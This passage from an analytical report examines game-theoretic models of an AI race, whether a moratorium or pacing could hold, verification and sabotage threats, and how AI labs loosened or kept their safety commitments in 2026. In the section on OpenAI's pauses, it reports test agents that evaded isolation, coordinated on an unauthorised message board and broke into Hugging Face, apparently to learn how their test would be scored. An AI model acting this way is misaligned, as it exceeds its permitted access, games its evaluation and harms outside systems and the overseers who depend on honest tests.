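|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 | The leader pauses and the follower races |

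Roussel and colleagues call the situation in the first two rows "Trust" and the one in the last row "Subversion". A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to wait, because it will probably win anyway, but makes the follower less willing, because a gamble is its best chance. Two evenly matched states could keep a joint pause if *C* was at least 1.6, but if one of them had an 88% chance of winning, the other would break the pause unless *C* was at least 3.6. A country that widens its lead so that it can risk a moratorium may therefore make its rival harder to persuade to join.

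Less certainty and a smaller prize both favour restraint. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold for two level states from 1.6 to about 0.8, and so does cutting *W* to 0.7. A higher risk from racing also lowers the threshold, which would be 2.9 if the risk were 5% instead of 15%, and 0.6 if it were 30%.

The "moratorium" in this model is milder than most real proposals. If both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence safely, and neither loses anything by waiting. A real moratorium might last for decades or leave some of the danger. If pausing left a 5% risk of catastrophe, the threshold for two evenly matched states would rise from 1.6 to 2.0.

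Leaders' beliefs about *C* matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived value of *C* has been rising since 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause and 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks from AI. They accept that there is still little room for a moratorium. The letter and the declaration show that people are worried, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival.

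### Two companies waiting for safety research

Slowing down is a less drastic step than a moratorium. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a law requiring it. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to one. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is below the companies' top speed.

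The best AI poses no danger while it stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster can happen at any time, and getting further ahead of safety knowledge never makes it less likely. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profits grow at a rate α when it advances at full speed and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival does.

The companies can pace each other. The one behind always goes at full speed. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safety line, then waits until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Once they are level and back at the line, both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. The leader gives up its lead in return for a rival that also has reason to stay within the line.

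Whether this works depends on the danger beyond the line. If both companies slow down, each loses only (1 − *g*)(α − β) in profit growth, because its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. A company that slows down alone loses (1 − *g*)α. If the danger is a constant λ a year, there are three cases:

- When λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race, and they cannot keep to a slower pace.
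- When λ is between the two amounts, pacing holds if both expect it, but so does perpetual racing.
- When λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing holds and perpetual racing doesn't, because even a company whose rival never slows would gain by waiting for a while.

If α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety knowledge advances at half the companies' top speed, the thresholds are 5% and 10% a year. At a danger of 7%, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of top speed, the thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%, because companies would lose less by waiting for it. Spending on safety research can therefore make companies more willing to wait, whereas in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model a modest safety improvement could make rivals more reckless.

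Under the same formulas, self-interest favours restraint less in a fast-growing industry. If α and β were ten times as high, the thresholds would be 50% and 100% a year, so the companies would keep racing despite dangers that would horrify most people. Even in a model where pacing would have worked from the start, it can fail if it begins late, because safety knowledge may be so far behind that the leader would rather keep racing than wait for it to catch up.

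Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. If a company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, the rival can race in secret until then and keep the lead it gains. Fudenberg and Koh find that this makes no difference when the danger is above the upper threshold. Between the thresholds, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay in seeing each other's progress is short enough. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 12% a year, companies facing a danger of 5.5% could tolerate a delay of about 17 months. At 5.1%, they could tolerate only about three months. If every yearly rate in the example were ten times as high, these delays would be a tenth as long.

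Outside evaluators with access to unreleased AI models would shorten the delay. This is another reason for the kind of inspection Amodei proposes, since it would protect a company that slowed down from a rival that secretly didn't. However, both companies in the model can also see exactly where the safety line is. Real companies can't, so one that wanted to speed up could argue in good faith that safety research had caught up.

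### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan divides the pressure to race into parts. In the paper's model, three companies each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Moving from the first to the second at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements.

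Gan asks how much safer an extra month of delay would have to make the world before a company would accept it. He measures this as a fall in cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period. A racing company would require a fall of 8.3% for each month of delay, which at this level of risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points.

Impatience accounts for 0.25, because Gan assumes that profits lose that much value for each month of delay. Harm to others adds 0.50, because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it creates and so needs three times as much benefit before it will wait. The contest for first place adds the remaining 7.5, because the prize is half of the industry's value and a company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning it instead of 33%.

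Under a common rule that set the same research share for everyone, only impatience would remain, since nobody could gain on anyone else. Gan repeats the calculation for a full-speed risk of 25%:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience (% a month) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harm imposed on others (% a month) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contest for first place (% a month) | 7.5 | about 1.0 |
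| Total (% a month) | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |

Gan's estimate of the contest's size depends on the assumption that racing companies put half their compute into research. Gan attributed to the contest whatever part of that share impatience and harm to others couldn't explain. The method also stops working when the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because no contest of this kind would then lead companies to choose exactly half. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although they don't ask about development at full speed.

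The contest and the harm to others multiply each other's effect on risk, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will accept more danger for any given prize. The contest's share of the danger therefore depends on which is removed first. At the 75% level, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%. The average is 65%, or 44% at the lower risk level, where harm to others matters slightly more than the contest.

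Even so, the results support the idea that the companies share an interest in restraint. The common rule in Gan's model maximises the companies' own profits and doesn't count the harm to everyone else. It still cuts research to 0.06% of compute and lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

If one company acting alone cut its research to 0.06%, its rivals would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

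Gan finds that companies would adopt the slower pace without a rule if they all published their findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear in full the danger that its research increased. But some companies would probably keep their best ideas private, and foreign rivals could read whatever the others published.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

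Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind. Gan's common rule takes 51 months longer than a race, so a lead of that size would cover only a small part of that delay.

Parrack, writing for Forethought in October 2026, thinks it is a mistake to measure the American lead in months. He considers pacing, which means capping the compute that companies spend on research while they continue to sell and use AI. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether it would endanger the United States. His case rests on a ninefold American advantage in compute, though 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at about sixteen to one.

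Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and does research 1.9 times as fast. By these estimates, it could match its counterpart's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as its counterpart, it would still move roughly 1.4 times as fast and extend its lead.

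The other use of compute is to run AI workers. Suppose the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and China puts half of its compute into research. If one American company matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for its businesses and armed forces. If three companies each matched it, the ratio would still be 15 to 1. Even with models no better than China's, the United States could deploy several AI defenders against every AI attacker.

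Parrack adds that pacing may cause less delay than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from theft.

China's progress also depends partly on America's. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the leaders by distilling their models, copying proven methods and training on similar data. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would reduce America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

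Parrack considers three objections to the compute argument, one of which is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. But if the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, any American company with more than a ninth of the US total would have more than all of China. China would also have to stop running AI for its own businesses and army if it put all its compute into one project.

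A more serious worry is that export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly. If China tripled its compute and America's stayed the same, the leading American company's advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to about 1.2, and its research would be less than 10% faster. New data centres take time to build and are hard to hide, so Washington would probably have some warning and could speed up again. It would have less warning if Chinese companies smuggled chips or rented them abroad. Pacing would also give China's chipmakers more time to improve.

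The remaining objection is that the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind by accident. This is quite possible, since estimates of the gap range from three to ten months. If China got three months ahead, an American company doing research 1.9 times as fast would need a little over three months to catch up. But that assumes the two sides' models are equally good, and a better model might speed up China's own research. It also assumes that China could do nothing irreversible in the meantime, so the compute advantage would do little to reassure someone who thinks even a brief lead could bring world domination.

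Supporters of a large lead think it would make restraint possible. Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it has defended its compute advantage. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has said that the country is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The same could be said of a two-year lead, since a month's delay would still bring China a month closer.

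## Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Even if the United States and China both decided they would be better off going slowly, each would have to rely on the other to keep its word later, when breaking it might bring a large reward. Premise 5 is that neither country can rely on the other to do this.

### The commitment problem

War is expensive, so two rational states should prefer to settle a dispute on roughly the terms that a war would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. First, each state knows more about its own strength and determination than its rival does, and it has reason to bluff. Second, the two may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive war, in which a state attacks because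 it expects to be weaker later.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting, and today each has an even chance of winning all of it. Next year one of them will have AI that raises its chance to 90%. The other, declining state can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting today. If it waits, the rising state can expect 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it will leave the declining state no more than 20. The rising state could promise to keep splitting everything equally, which would be better for both than war today. But next year it could gain at least 30 by breaking that promise, and no court could stop it, so the declining state does better to attack now.

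Each side would lose far more than this in a war between nuclear powers. If each expected to lose 60, fighting today would be worth −10 to the declining state, which would do better to accept a bad bargain. But it might lose very little by sabotaging a few data centres, so the commitment problem is more likely to lead to limited attacks than to all-out war.

The problem affects both sides of a deal on AI, since the leader has to promise not to exploit its lead and a follower has to promise not to use a pause to catch up. Inspectors could in principle check the follower's promise during the pause, but not the leader's, which is about what the leader will do once it is too strong for anyone to punish. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and considers the commitment problem the more dangerous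 of the two.

### What a leader could promise

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never "trample" them, meaning use an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest are not sure such an advantage is possible. But a rival that expected the United States to gain one might attack first, so a believable promise would make the United States safer too.

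They see two obstacles to believing such a promise. Fear of sanctions or a bad reputation restrains countries today, but might do little to restrain one that had outgrown all the others. Intentions also change. A president who means the promise may be succeeded by one who doesn't, or may change their mind after gaining so much power.

A government can try to prove that its promise of restraint is sincere by spending money in advance. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to prevent the war, while the aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would also gain the chance to dominate. Spending in advance therefore does not prove that a government is restrained. A penalty that the government pays only if it breaks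 its promise works better, and if the penalty is above 50, even the aggressive government will keep its word.

It is hard to find a penalty that large. American voters, for example, might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. These are the main options that Patell and Guest consider:

| Measure | How it would restrain the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
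| Public pledges and diplomacy | Breaking a pledge would damage its reputation | Pledges are cheap, and a dominant country may not care about its reputation |
| Model specifications (documents setting out how an AI should behave) that require respect for other states' sovereignty | Its AI would refuse to help with trampling | Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably |
| A bigger role for Congress in decisions to attack | The president would have to consult others first | A quick attack by machines might fall outside the law's definition of armed conflict |
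| Escrow | It would forfeit assets held by a third party | A sum that is large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made rich |
| "Active shields" | Its weapons could fire only in response to an attack | Rivals would have to be sure that it had few ordinary weapons left |
| Automatic degradation | A first strike would shut down some of its own key systems | An enemy might fake the signal that triggers the shutdown |

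The last three are speculative, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept them today. The most practical form of escrow may be to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack two places at once.

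An American promise of restraint is hardest to believe when a rival is certain that the United States will gain a lead. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival holds back from war only if the chance of being trampled is no greater than the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer from being trampled. If war would do it 20 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100, it will tolerate a chance of up to 20%.

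Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it to trample the rival. The combined chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%, which is above the 20% the rival will tolerate, so it attacks. If pledges and safeguards lowered the 80% to 60%, the combined chance would fall to 18% and the rival would hold back. But if the rival were already certain of the first two points, the same pledges and safeguards would lower the danger only from 80% to 60%, still three times what it will tolerate.

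A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, and then the promise has to hold only until it does. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI can't cancel out nuclear deterrence, and concludes that this weakens the case for extreme measures to stop another state from reaching advanced AI first. If he is right about deterrence, China and Russia have less to fear from a broken promise.

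Doubt about whether anyone can achieve world domination probably makes states more patient, but they could easily become less patient if they don't know what a rival is hiding. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the main danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals' AI can do and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable.

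### What inspectors could check

A follower's promise not to catch up during a pause depends on verification. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The two countries would promise in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, and would pause development of more capable models from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters of chips.

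Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are used for. The same chips can be used to serve customers, do safety research or train a more capable model, so inspectors would also need training records or access to the companies' work. Outside evaluators could test the models they were given, and evaluators embedded at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI might also notice undeclared projects.

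It is much harder to prove that no hidden model exists. Patell and Guest think this might require tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country. Even a model that passes inspection may not stay safe, since anyone with its weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

Progress in algorithms may be the hardest thing to check. If a researcher finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, the country can do twice as much training with the same chips, and inspectors who count chips would see no change. Researchers could also test many such ideas in experiments small enough to pass for ordinary work.

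Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities, but military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military AI recognisable. This could help with weapons treaties but would do less to sustain a pause, because a secret civilian model could be just as useful to a country trying to get ahead.

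### Why the time to respond shrinks

A pause also fails if inspectors discover cheating too late. In 1989 an American government assessment of START, a treaty to limit nuclear weapons that was then being negotiated, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan's model is mostly about the time available for countermeasures.

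In the model, a follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap *G* each month. If *a* is constant and the leader stops, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) months

The follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lag. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

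If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. But they keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. So the later in the pause a follower secretly resumes its research, the more compute it has and the faster it catches up.

Gan then gives each outcome a value. A pause that both countries respect is worth 2.5 to each, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2 to the cheater. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the rival restarts and both are back in the race. With a chance *q* of being caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

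1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5

which requires *q* to be at least 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep that chance, and monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, because that is all it gains from a pause compared with a race.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Worth paying? |
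|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

With these numbers, the pause can last for about 19 months, far less than Plan A's five years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. Each month the leader needs to restart its programme shortens the pause by about four months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the pause can last for about 25 months, because it is then more valuable to both.

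Gan chose the values himself and offers no evidence for them, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the dates. The baseline may also overstate how long a pause could last. It assumes that the follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, while Parrack estimates that China has about a ninth of America's compute. If China did that much more of its own research and learned correspondingly less from the United States, Gan's results for closer rivals suggest that the pause would last only about three to eight months.

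A 32% chance of being caught may be enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but it would not reassure a nervous government, because 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed. However, Gan counts the follower as the winner once it passes the leader's paused model. If the winner is instead whoever first builds AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, the leader in his simulation can pause for three years, be overtaken and still win.

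The threat to restart has to be believable too. If a race carried the roughly 80% risk of catastrophe in Gan's more dangerous scenario, the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than race. A race would be safe enough to make the threat believable only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10 monitoring would cost too much. A treaty that limited new data centres as well as training might last longer, because growth in compute shortens the time to respond in Gan's model.

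### Threatening the leader's data centres

Another approach is to rely on threats instead of promises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project by secretly spoiling its training runs or, if necessary, physically attacking its data centres. A leader's promises would matter less, because its rivals wouldn't let it get far enough ahead to break them.

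In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr argues that a standoff in which the United States and China threaten to attack each other's AI projects would be very unstable. He doesn't find the threat credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Nor is it obvious when a rival's project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other, and a false alarm could start a war. A hotline for AI incidents between Washington and Beijing might clear up some misunderstandings, but it couldn't settle how much progress would justify an attack.

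Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* adds that deterrence can't stabilise a winner-takes-all race, because leaders may consider losing sovereignty worse than destruction.

Limited sabotage is more plausible than a massive strike. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that a state may be hard to deter from a cyberattack or an assassination if it expects not to be identified. A state that is losing the race might even accept equal damage to its own AI projects, since it has less to lose. But Mueller also suggests that China might prefer not to attack at all, because it could let the Americans do the expensive research, then steal the results and try to make better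 use of them. Sabotage would only slow that down.

Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that trust is too low for these promises to be enough, so he also wants better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. His plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country control. AI has been improving faster since he wrote in February 2026, which leaves less time for those steps but doesn't show that they will all happen at once.

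*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, develops the idea of resilience. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter whatever military capabilities its rivals' AI produced, so that it could avoid disaster whichever country reached AGI first. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues that resilience should be a core part of competing in AI.

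A country that can survive a rival's lead has less need to trust the rival's promises. In the earlier game where winning is worth 100, suppose defences raised the value of losing from 40 to 80. A country would then benefit from matching a racing rival only up to a joint risk of 20%, down from 49%. Most such defences also threaten nobody. But they have to work against weapons that nobody has invented yet, and a government that doubted them would go back to racing.

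### Sharing the gains

The leader could also make losing less bad by sharing what it gains. Suppose that in the same game losing is worth 40, and the winner has promised to give the loser 25 of its 100. Winning is now worth 75 and losing 65. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5, while holding back together is still worth (75 + 65)/2 = 70, so neither country has a reason to race if it expects the other to hold back. Without the transfer, racing alone would be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90.

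Sharing could take several forms. Mueller mentions joint development and exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies. Patell and Guest suggest that if the United States used AI to fight disease, rivals would benefit too and might see its progress as less threatening. Amodei's 2024 proposal was narrower, since it offered the benefits to countries that supported a coalition of democracies.

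But sharing runs into the commitment problem again, because a leader that had pulled far ahead could stop sharing. Mueller recommends benefits that continue only as long as the other side behaves well, and agreements that give both sides little reason to leave. This protects the leader from a follower that takes the benefits and races anyway, but it doesn't protect the follower from a leader that stops sharing. Publishing a cure for a disease does protect the follower, because the leader can't take it back, but for the same reason the leader can't use it to reward continued restraint. The leader could also share its best models, which would give the follower something of lasting value, but it would give up much of its lead. Mueller also warns that shared technology can make a rival both less suspicious and better able to attack.

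## What leading developers have done under competition

AI companies make promises of restraint too, mostly to the public, and when they change one, they usually explain why in writing. If the argument for racing is right, these promises should weaken as rivals get closer, or come with conditions about what rivals do, and several have. But in the second half of 2026, the leading companies also held back at some loss to themselves.

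### Promises that companies dropped or loosened

In 2018, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory, OpenAI published a charter. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI was declaring no hostility to a careful rival's victory. But OpenAI would decide which rivals counted as careful, and the same charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge.

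The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so the company has not formally withdrawn the promise. But Altman (2026) left it out of the company's new principles, which he set out that April in *Our principles*. He wrote instead that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He did not say what would trigger this, and he did not offer to stop competing. Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

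Rivalry is one possible reason. Anthropic, the obvious candidate for a safety-conscious project, had caught up with OpenAI in valuation that month, at about $800 billion. Altman also seems to have changed his mind about AGI. He compared it to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and wrote that the answer was to share the technology so widely that nobody controlled it. Someone who believes that has little reason to help any single project build AGI first.

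In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. The company said it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

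These conditions rule out simply copying the most careless company, but that company can still influence everyone else's standards, because a developer that only has to be somewhat more careful than its worst rival can relax whenever the rival does. The condition about overall risk may not help much either, because once one dangerous model is available, a second adds less danger.

Anthropic's change in February 2026 was more explicit. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe, whatever other companies did. The new version dropped that promise. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company had hoped its example would lead to legislation or a treaty, which had not happened. He added that if Anthropic stopped training frontier models while others went ahead,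 it would lose credibility when talking about the risks.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the policy, gave another reason. The old commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, for little benefit to safety. The admission is embarrassing for a company, which makes it easier to believe. It also suggests that a strict promise can make a company less honest if keeping it would badly hurt the company.

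Anthropic says it will keep to the original terms if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in roughly the same way, though Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has such a lead. The new policy says the company "cannot" make certain commitments alone. Transformer objected to this wording and said "will not" would be more accurate.

In the same week Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The Trump administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 28 February OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon in its place, as the argument for racing would predict. But some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, and Anthropic's valuation kept rising. Even under competition, Anthropic was therefore willing to lose a very large customer over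 a principle, though it gave up its promise to pause that week rather than fall behind in building the next model.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI would score the agents' test.

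On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on models it planned to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety work.

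Besides the break-in, OpenAI cited early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The company used the two weeks to secure its research systems, extend its monitoring and have testers attack its defences. It continued smaller training runs and had released Astra by 11 September.

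OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also reportedly cancelled the release of a new model late that month, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) describes the cancellation as a decision not to proceed "at least for now".

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, OpenAI wrote, without giving a figure, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause can't have ruined OpenAI's competitive position, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and that model was close to Anthropic's best. A developer may therefore be able to pause for a few weeks and remain competitive even in a close race, which is some evidence against the strictest version of premise 4. A longer pause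 could have very different results.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that are not training a model can often serve customers instead, so OpenAI would have given up less by pausing training in September than at a time when it had chips to spare. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears, though this doesn't show that the safety reasons were a pretext.

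### The call to pace the frontier

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Siddiqui reports that Altman was already talking to his staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies.

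Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He cited AI's growing role in its own development and the Hugging Face break-in, and urged every developer to act as if the break-in had happened to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

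Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little with the extra time. He compared studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

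His plan had three steps, each harder than the last:

1. Every frontier developer would admit a permanent team of outside evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
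3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Only the first of Amodei's three steps was unconditional, and it does not slow any developer down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his further condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

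Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that the heads of the three other top American developers agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei within a day. Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but he proposed no policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not stop companies from racing to develop them.

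Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Their quick agreement fits a coordination game at least as well, because in a prisoner's dilemma asking rivals to slow down would be pointless without a way to bind them. But a company that planned to race would also have said yes, because it loses nothing by agreeing in public.

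The agreement proved difficult to carry out. OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, found that the companies' concern about competition law made many people suspicious of their motives. Amodei had written that agreeing on a pace would require a waiver from competition law, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI and citing Amodei's and Altman's remarks as evidence.

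OpenAI and Anthropic had also planned to test each other's models. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal collapsed after reaching the stage of drafting contracts. In October, Altman was still taking employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. In *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, The Information expected that the company would find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

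### Evaluators inside the companies

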